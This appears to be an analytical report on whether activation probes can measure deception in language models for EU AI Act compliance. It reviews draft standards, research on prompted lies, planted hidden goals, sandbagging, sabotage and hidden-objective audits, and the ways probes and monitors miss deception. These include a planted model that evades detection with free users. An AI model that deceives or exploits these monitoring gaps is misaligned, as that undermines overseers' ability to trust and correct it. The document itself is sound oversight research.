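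The same draft, prEN 18228, defines "state of the art" as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", which doesn't necessarily include research at an experimental stage. The Code uses the term to mean the forefront of research. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested could therefore be state of the art under the Code but too immature for the standard. If a future standard for models used the draft's definition, providers would find it much easier to choose protocols that are both standardised and state of the art, as Article 55 requires. But those protocols would mostly be older, and a provider could ignore newer methods that examine the model's internals.

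*Accuracy and robustness.* These two subjects shared one draft in February 2026 but now have separate ones. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the scope of the accuracy part as terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems. The robustness part is at an early stage, since DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the German project's start date.

Related international standards suggest what kind of evidence to expect. According to ETUC, ISO/IEC 23282, on language systems, concerns "the quality of a system's results", meaning its outputs. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, on the robustness of neural networks, uses statistics to explore the range of inputs a network might receive. A tester following it would typically vary the inputs and check whether performance held up.

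*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the legal requirements into a list of practical checks. The list has a similar emphasis, with only one of its seven methods for robustness and safety targeting the model itself. That method tests calibration, meaning whether a model that reports 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time. The tester compares two outputs, the answer and the stated confidence, and needs no activations.

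*Logging and transparency.* CEN's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. It requires that a system be able to record events automatically, such as changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computing load and security status. A provider that ran a deception probe on live conversations could log its alerts as events, though the examples don't suggest that the drafters had this in mind. The draft itself uses "probe" to mean a fingerprint or other biometric sample for comparison with a database. The transparency draft is further behind, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the German version for January 2027.

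*Human oversight.* The draft standard, prEN 18229-3, was open for comment in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its clause on "interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools" is about how an operator should read a result, although the title sounds closer to interpretability than anything else in the drafts. The DIN table of contents divides the clause into support for the people who oversee a system and training material for them. Until the standard is ready, national authorities are publishing their own guidance, such as the guideline on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

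*Cybersecurity.* CEN's *prEN 18282* records that the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) treats a model's internals mainly as something to protect, because an attacker who extracts the model's parameters has breached its confidentiality. The draft also has clauses on detecting "model poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a component that the developer then uses in training. A poisoned model might behave normally until it meets a secret trigger phrase, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase could run thousands of ordinary tests without detecting the poisoning. An internal measurement might help detect it. If a particular technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft lets a provider use another, provided the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

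That opening is narrow because the draft concerns attacks by malicious third parties. If a model learned to deceive during its developer's own training, no attacker was involved, so the problem would fall under risk management instead.

### Explaining a decision, explaining a model and measuring a trait

Some discussions of the Act use the word "interpretability" in ways that make the law seem to require more about model internals than it does. Suppose an employer uses a CV-sorting tool built on a language model, and the tool ranks an applicant too low for an interview.

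Article 13 requires the provider to make the tool transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output and use it properly. Under Article 14, the employee who supervises the tool must be able to understand its limits, interpret its rankings correctly and overrule them. If the employer rejects the applicant on the basis of the ranking, Article 86 gives the applicant a right to have the employer explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision.

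All three articles are about the use of a high-risk system. A provider could often comply with Articles 13 and 14 through clear instructions, a well-designed screen and an override button. Buscemi and colleagues list seven methods for checking human oversight, all of them controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over, rather than tests of the model. A deceptiveness score would do little to help the applicant, who wants to know whether a gap in employment or a missing qualification counted against them.

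ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 covers "objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability" of machine learning models and AI systems, according to its title in the Portail Qualité list. It is a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full standard, and it isn't one of the European standards under the Commission's request. An explanation might, for example, show which words in a CV most affected its rank. That would give some information about how the model reached one result, but not about how often the model misleads people.

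Measuring a trait from activations produces a score for a lasting tendency, intended for testers and regulators. The score must rise and fall with the trait, and one that is easy to read can still be wrong. An explanation of a decision must state the reasons correctly and be clear to its reader. A provider might cite ISO/IEC TS 6254 or the clause on interpretation tools in support of its deceptiveness probe, but both address explanations rather than trait measurement.

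Some evaluation frameworks use the word "internal" in another sense. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's text from its "internal likelihood scores", the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. A tester can use these scores to see which of four answers a model assigns the highest probability, without having it write anything. But the probabilities are the network's final output, and some companies supply them to ordinary customers. Scoring them doesn't measure the activations in earlier layers, where researchers usually look for traits.

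### What a standard for probes would have to fix

None of the major projects in the Portail Qualité list has a title about measuring a model's traits from its activations. The closest projects are about testing more generally. ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, are developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. ETUC reports that they have also approved a new project, ISO/IEC 26200, which will define testing methods and performance criteria for large language models. Either could later include internal measurements.

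A full standard for probes would probably be premature. JTC 21 took five years from its founding to produce its quality management standard, even though companies have understood quality management for decades. Interpretability researchers changed their minds about something as basic as neurons within months. A shared protocol that developers could revise every year would be a better first step, but it would have to settle the same four matters as a standard.

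The first is reference models. Probes need something like the known weights that laboratories use to check their scales. A public institute could keep a set of models that researchers had trained to deceive under known conditions, along with honest models that were otherwise as similar as possible. The standard would have to specify a procedure for building probes rather than a single deceptiveness direction, because the activations of different models don't correspond. Each team would follow the procedure on the reference models, show that the resulting probes distinguished the deceptive models from the honest ones, and only then apply the procedure to its own model.

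The set would have to be fairly large. If a recipe identified nine out of ten deceptive models, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 55 to 99.7 percent, so it might catch nearly all deceptive models or little more than half. With 90 out of 100, the interval would narrow to roughly 82 to 95 percent. Training a hundred deceptive models is feasible if they are small, but then nobody would know whether the success rate held for a model many times larger, or for deception that a researcher had not deliberately introduced. A provider could reduce this uncertainty by making deceptive variants of its own model, but that would mean creating dangerous models on purpose.

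Second, the standard would need a list of compulsory controls to catch probes that respond to something other than the trait. One would be to compare the probe with random directions. Another would be to shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" at random, rebuild the probe and check that it no longer worked on new examples. If it still did, the test would be flawed. A third would be to include honest answers written in the style of the deceptive ones.

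Third, it would have to specify how to report errors. Raza and colleagues offer some useful rules, although they wrote them for outputs. Evaluators give a confidence interval with every score, report negative results, and mark a property they could not measure "not applicable" instead of giving it a zero. They also specify in advance which scoring method each test uses, because the same model can score differently under two methods. For a probe, the equivalent would be to fix the layer, token rule and threshold in advance.

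A standard could also make probes comparable without a common scale. Each provider could set its threshold so that its probe flagged 1 percent of honest answers in a shared set of test scenarios, then report the share of known lies the probe caught. If one probe caught 80 percent and another 40 percent, the AI Office could tell that the first was the better detector without knowing what a score of 1.8 meant on either. It could not tell which model was more honest, because these figures measure only how well the probes detect lies. To judge the models, it would need to compare how often each probe flagged answers in the same new scenarios, and correct for the lies each probe misses and the honest answers it flags.

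The fourth matter is when to repeat the measurement. Developers change their models often, and a direction that worked before further training may work less well afterwards. Some provisions in the drafts for high-risk systems could serve as templates for a rule. The logging draft covers events that may indicate a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The cybersecurity draft has a clause on "life cycle triggers" for testing. A rule for probes could require a quick check on a fixed set of examples after any further training, and a full rebuild if the share of lies caught fell by more than a stated amount. If the developer had trained the model against the probe, rechecking the same probe would prove little, so the rule should require a new probe.

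Even a rule that required repeating the measurement after new training would miss some changes. Nannini and colleagues point out that an AI agent can change its behaviour during use, for example as it accumulates memories, without anyone retraining the model. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. The standard would therefore also need to set a regular interval for repeating the measurement on records of real use.

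## How well do internal measurements detect a trait or predict behaviour?

A shared protocol for probes would require providers to report how many lies a probe catches and how many honest answers it wrongly flags. Researchers already publish such figures, but mostly for deception they arranged themselves. In some experiments researchers instruct the model to lie (*prompted* deception), and in others they train a tendency to deceive into it (*planted* deception). A provider has to look for deception that arises by itself during ordinary training, which is rarer and much harder to label.

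In many of these experiments, probes now do very well at giving lies higher scores than honest answers. They are much less reliable at flagging deception when it occurs, and a probe finding no deception is still weak evidence that a model doesn't deceive.

### Prompted lies

In the best-known experiment, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed a model to be honest or deceptive, trained a probe on its activations and tested the probe in new situations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) lists four of the test sets: one on role play, two on insider trading and one on sandbagging. The lies used to train the probe were prompted, but *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) classifies the insider-trading cases as spontaneous.

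The probe's headline result was that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of honest ones, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives its AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026) and could reproduce the 96 percent figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, whereas the described method gives each answer one average score. When they set the threshold so that 1 percent of whole answers exceeded it, detection on the role-play set fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The lower figure is safer to rely on, although it comes from a single replication.

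Cooney and colleagues also ran a much broader test of prompted lying. They gave 31 open models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, various reasons to lie in response to trivia questions the models could answer correctly. They scored each detector by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it correctly identifies, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's method had a median of 0.84. All four detectors did better on more capable models. This is encouraging because most earlier evidence came from models well behind the leading ones.

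Internal measurement has its clearest advantage over reading outputs when a model lies confidently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compared two detectors on Gemma 2 9B, which had been told to conceal answers it knew. One detector used only the model's output probabilities, and the other used its activations. As the false answers became more confident, the output detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the activation detector's stayed near 0.95. The experiment covers only one model and one way of making it lie.

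### Lies unlike the training examples

A probe trained on one kind of lie often misses others. Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test this. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers generated by four open models. Some of the lies are prompted, some come from models under pressure, and two datasets come from models deliberately given a habit of lying. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions, probes performed close to chance on most of the datasets.

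In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that they know it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Bad labels may explain some of the benchmark's difficulty. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check a related dataset built from the same hazardous questions, and the model disagreed with the answer marked as correct for 34 percent of the supposed lies.

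Al Zami and colleagues have since improved on the original probes without using any labelled lies. They had each model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of roles. On Llama, this direction reached an average AUROC of 0.90 over five datasets, compared with 0.68 for the benchmark's probe. It also did better on Mistral and Gemma models, but on a Qwen model it scored 0.44, worse than guessing. A provider could not have known in advance whether the method would work on its own model.

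Even on the models where the new direction worked, it missed more than half of the lies when false alarms were kept rare. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, setting the threshold to flag 1 percent of each dataset's honest answers. At that threshold, the highest share of lies any detector caught on any model was 47 percent.

### Planted goals

A model with a hidden goal would worry a regulator more than one that lies on request. To imitate a model with a hidden goal, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. One fabricates academic citations on AI safety, and another deliberately does badly at mathematics when the question is in English. Because a model can learn to repeat a false denial automatically, many earlier models of this kind may not have been lying. The researchers therefore kept only answers where the model's written reasoning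 showed that it knew about the behaviour.

Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, which reads activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the way the answers were selected favoured it.

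Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, overturned part of that result in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of material. They also used larger probes, the best of which combine activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested the probes on seven of the planted behaviours from the June study and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two models that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the model that underperforms at mathematics.

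The comparison with the June finding is not exact, because Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about goals it had and goals it lacked, and kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had also flagged. Still, probes can clearly detect many planted goals, and the June finding that they mostly fail no longer holds in general.

Detecting these lies may not require activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also followed each denial with a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie. This simple score had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. An outsider can compute it from output probabilities, which some companies supply to customers.

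Results from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition that used planted and prompted liars, support the same conclusion. One of the leading entries asked the suspect model to judge its own transcript. Al Zami and colleagues estimate that their main detector, which passively reads activations, would have placed 16th of 30.

The same FAR.AI probes detect prompted sabotage well. In SHADE-Arena, where an agent secretly works on a harmful side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on a large Qwen model, and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.977. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on the model Kimi K3. The researchers set the threshold for that rate on the test data, so performance on new data could be somewhat worse. The probes were still improving with more training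 data when the researchers ran out of it.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

The best evidence on deception that researchers did not set up also comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who put 90 politically sensitive questions to six models developed in China. Such models often repeat official positions on these questions, and the false answers came from their developers' training. On all but the smallest model, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, although the probes' training data included no political falsehoods. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because an AI judge first removed every answer that was neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive.

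Probes do less well on ordinary mistakes. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested whether probes could detect errors in models' calls to software tools. To catch 90 percent of the errors in models with about 70 billion parameters, the probes also had to flag roughly 34 percent of the correct calls. For models with about 8 billion parameters, they had to flag 50 to 60 percent. A mistaken call involves no lie, so these results provide little evidence about deception, but they suggest that natural failures can be harder to distinguish from correct behaviour than staged ones.

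Predicting what a model will do is a different task from recognising what it has just done. Persona vectors can predict how strongly an answer will show a trait, at least when the cases differ a lot. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict a specific action. An agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

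### Good rankings and poor alarms

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still catch no lies when few false positives are allowed. The AUROC compares the scores of all lies with those of all honest answers, whereas the detection rate at a low false-positive rate depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring honest answers.

Suppose a probe scores 1,000 honest answers and 100 lies. Twenty honest answers score higher than every lie, and the other 980 score lower than every lie, so the AUROC is 980/1,000, or 0.98. If the provider accepts only 10 false alarms (1 percent), the threshold must be above all the lies, and the probe detects none of them. The probe detects all 100 if the provider accepts 20 false alarms (2 percent).

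Real probes can be nearly as sensitive to the threshold:

| Study and target | How the behaviour arose | AUROC | False alarms allowed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | agents under pressure | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | agents under pressure | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| Al Zami and colleagues, denying hazardous knowledge | models under pressure | 0.936 | 1% | 0% |
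| Gao, obeying an attacker's hidden text | by itself, after an attack | 0.922 | 5% | 0% |
| Gao, refusing a request (activations plus visible text) | by itself | 0.935 | 5% | 71.9% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denying a hidden goal | planted | 0.997 | 2% | 94% |

The *AgentDecept* figures come from a probe on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, but the agents were Gemini models. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in a text and did not measure anything inside the model that wrote it. A provider could use such a monitor, but could not call its score an internal measurement of the model being monitored.

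The false-alarm rate in use can also differ from the one the provider chose. In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant to give 10 percent false alarms gave 18.7 to 20 percent on new cases. Small samples are one cause. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at most α, a provider needs at least

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent honest cases, even if it sets the threshold at the highest score among them. That makes 59 cases for a limit of 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases. Gao had only 23 for one benchmark, too few to certify even a 10 percent limit, and declined to set a threshold at all.

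False alarms also add up over a long task. If each step of an agent's task has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a task with 100 harmless steps has a 63 percent chance of at least one. A provider that reports a false-alarm rate should therefore say whether the rate is per token, per answer or per task. The mistake in the Goldowsky-Dill code was to confuse units of this kind.

Updating the model can also change a probe's false-alarm rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of probes for harmful requests to give 1 percent false alarms, then kept those thresholds while replacing the underlying model with a later or further-trained version. Across 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to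 15.12 percent. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so a provider that rechecked only the AUROC after an update would have missed the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. The reset takes little work, so a provider has little reason to skip it.

### Probes in a live service

Google has gone further than most developers in putting probes to practical use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes classify user input and don't measure a trait of the model, but they show what it takes to make a probe work outside the laboratory.

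Long prompts were the main problem. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the score of a short harmful request. The team's preferred design averages over short windows and takes the highest result, and it missed 3 percent of these attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of short, ordinary prompts and missed 8.6 percent of short attacks. It did worse on harder attacks, missing 26 percent of those spread over several turns of conversation and 42 percent of those that another AI model had rewritten as a story.

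Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8 percent in the best version, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. The probe by itself cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. All these figures come from test sets, some built from real traffic, not from the live service.

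A deception monitor could use the same arrangement, with the probe flagging answers for closer review. Its results would be harder to check, because a cybersecurity expert can tell from reading a request whether it asks for an attack, but nobody can tell from reading an answer whether the model believed it.

### Sparse autoencoders and audits of hidden objectives

Sparse autoencoders break activations into features that people can label, which might make them a better basis for a detector than raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The tasks measured only whether a probe could identify a property of a text from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and none involved a planted or prompted trait.

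The experiment reproduces the choice a practitioner would face. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained several ordinary probes, picked the best on one set of examples and measured its AUROC on another. They then repeated this with probes built on sparse autoencoder features among the candidates. These probes were picked in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average AUROC. The researchers expected the features to help in harder conditions, so they tested small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test texts unlike the training texts. On average, the features didn't help in any of these conditions.

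These results favour plain probes for a trait that someone has already named, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, tested whether investigators could find an objective planted in a model. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit biases in the *reward model*, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal that objective. The model also exploited biases that had not appeared in its training, which Cooney and colleagues count among the best evidence that a planted goal was real. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three found the objective.

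Three out of four teams succeeding is an impressive result for auditing, but four teams are far too few to show how much any one method, including access to the model's internals, contributed. The same people can't repeat the experiment because they now know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved that problem by replacing the teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could give up to ten guesses per run. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs.

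The best tools did not use activations. In one, a helper model writes many text openings and the suspect model continues them outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58 percent. Another, which has the suspect model write the user's next message, reached 53.2 percent. Marks and colleagues had used simpler versions of both in their audit.

Tools that use the model's internals gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing, apparently because noisy results distracted the agent. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Their one clear success was with a model that opposed AI regulation, which the agent identified in eight of 16 runs instead of one. With two of the tools that need no activations,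 the agent identified it in 15 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a stronger one might make better use of the same internal evidence. The results also depend on the planted models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that audits without internal access succeed more often when a model tends to state its planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools could have a larger advantage with a model that had learned not to state its bias. Taylor and colleagues ran an audit of this sort in 2025, and access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

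### From flags to an estimate of how often a model deceives

To work out what share of a probe's flags are right, a regulator needs to know how common deception is, as well as the probe's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of lies and flags 1 percent of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, the probe flags 95 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9 percent, are right. If the probe caught 47 percent of lies, the best figure that Al Zami and colleagues found at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, about 4.5 percent of its flags would be right.

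Someone therefore has to read the flagged answers, or the provider has to correct for the errors statistically. The correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. If a share θ of answers is deceptive, the flags come from lies the probe catches and honest answers it wrongly flags:

flag rate = θ × detection rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

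Solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the probe flags 1.2 percent of answers, the estimated share of deceptive answers is (1.2 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 0.21 percent. This estimate depends on the detection and false-alarm rates being correct. If the probe detects 40 percent of lies rather than 95 percent, the estimate rises to 0.51 percent. If the false-alarm rate is 1.2 percent rather than 1 percent, the estimate falls to zero.

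| Flag rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Estimated share of deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 95% | 1% | 0.21% |
| 1.2% | 40% | 1% | 0.51% |
| 1.2% | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| 1.2% | 95% | 1.2% | 0% |

The 20 percent estimate comes from dividing by a very small number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the correction unstable when a detector is barely better than chance.

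For a rare behaviour, the false-alarm rate is usually the harder number to measure precisely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that, in content moderation, measuring a small false-alarm rate takes many confirmed negatives. To measure a rate of about 1 percent to within a tenth of a percentage point, a provider would need about 38,000 answers that it knows to be honest. Chance also affects the flag rate. If the 1.2 percent flag rate came from 10,000 answers, its 95 percent interval would run from 0.99 to 1.41 percent, and the estimated share of deceptive answers would run from zero to about 0.44 percent.

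An unnoticed change in the false-alarm rate would do more damage than either. Suppose a model update raised a deception probe's rate from 1 to 15 percent, much like the worst case Shire and Kim found. A provider that still assumed 1 percent would conclude that a model that never lied was lying in about 15 percent of its answers.

### Why absence is harder to show

For compliance, a provider usually has to support the claim that its model deceives rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable. That requires knowing what share of the model's lies the probe would have caught, including lies unlike any in the tests. To show that a model does deceive, the provider needs only one answer that staff can confirm is deceptive.

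Suppose a probe monitors 3,000 answers, staff check every flag, and none turns out to be a lie. If a share p of answers is deceptive and the probe catches a share d of them, the chance of this result is

(1 − dp)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls below 5 percent once dp exceeds about 0.1 percent. If the probe catches 95 percent of lies, the provider can therefore be fairly confident that at most 0.105 percent of answers are deceptive. That limit rises to 0.25 percent if the probe catches 40 percent of lies, and to 5 percent if it catches 2 percent, although the evidence looks identical in all three cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI judges that monitor commercial agents: a very low flag rate from an insensitive detector is almost no evidence of how common the problem is.

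Even a very good probe can have a detection rate of 2 percent. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users of the free service. When business customers asked about the hidden goal, a probe caught 94 percent of the false denials, at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. When free users asked, it caught 2 percent, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model may in some sense not "believe" it has the goal while talking to a free user.

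An auditor who tested the free version would learn nothing from a clean result. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has the goal, asks about it once, and the probe does not flag the denial. That estimate should fall to (0.1 × 0.06) / (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.98), or about 0.7 percent, in the business setting, but stay at 10 percent in the free setting. The auditor can't tell which calculation applies without already knowing what triggers the behaviour.

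Testing on more planted models would only partly reduce this uncertainty. To measure a detection rate, researchers need statements they know to be lies, so they have to establish what the model believes by a method other than the detector. Cooney and colleagues note that this limits the tests to lies that are detectable in at least one way. Their planted models also weren't trained to evade the detectors, and a model with such training could be harder to catch.

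Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using lie detectors alongside other tools to help auditors find problems and the more ambitious goal of using them to support a claim such as "model M does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 percent confidence. In June 2026 they judged the more ambitious goal to be well out of reach. The October probes are much better detectors, but Hollinsworth and colleagues still think that ambitious audits before release will first require a better understanding of when a model's different personas become active.

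## Does a probe measure the trait it is named after?

A high detection rate shows that a probe flags the answers researchers have labelled as lies, but the probe may be responding to something else those answers have in common. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the trait it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, uses intelligence as its example. A model that does well on an intelligence benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the benchmark's construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Similarly, a deceptiveness score would be of little use to the AI Office if it turned out to measure disobedience.

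### Things that go along with lying

Suppose a model is told to put its answers in square brackets, and a user asks for 7 + 6. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A lie detector should rate the first as more honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used answers like these to test eight probes from earlier work. On Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the probes usually rated the false answers as more honest. One did well but got every comparison backwards in another test. The researchers suspect that because developers train models to be honest, a dishonest answer is normally also a disobedient one, so a probe can learn to detect disobedience instead.

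They also tested two other correlates of truth. One is how likely the model is to give an answer, since true answers are usually more likely. The other is what a character believes, as when the model plays someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 = 13. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

Role play caused similar failures. The researchers had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and compared the false answers with true ones the same models gave as ordinary assistants. Most probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But the system prompt alone was enough to distinguish the false answers from the true ones. When the researchers used the character's prompt for both kinds of answer, the AUROC of the "did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

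A probe for lying can also detect the instruction to lie, which is only a correlate of lying. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.90, but its AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies the models told without an instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on uninstructed political falsehoods with more varied training data, so the problem may be narrow training data rather than probes in general.

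Probes can also flag honest text as deceptive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on honest examples that kept the surface features of deceptive ones, and found high false-alarm rates. They list high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters and negative sentiment among the features that can mislead a probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that early truth probes failed even on negated statements.

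### Controls for correlates

Researchers have had a general check for this problem since 2019. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. This is a *control task*. The random labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between the two results:

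selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations because the network can memorise almost anything. Selectivity can also affect the choice of layer. The linear probe was more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26 points).

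*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out a flaw in the original design of control tasks, which give a word like "love" the same label every time, although it can be a noun or a verb. The task therefore doesn't look much like real language, and the best way to solve it is pure memorisation. The paper still agrees that probes need controls, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as a baseline.

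Newer controls test whether a probe relies on a specific correlate of the trait. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when researchers transplant them. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on them. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. A provider could similarly shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" within each test scenario and train a new probe. If the new probe did as well as the original, the original had probably learned to recognise scenarios.

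A classifier that sees only the words of a text is an even easier control to run. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, using prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from other sources, their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. The probes were therefore partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful.

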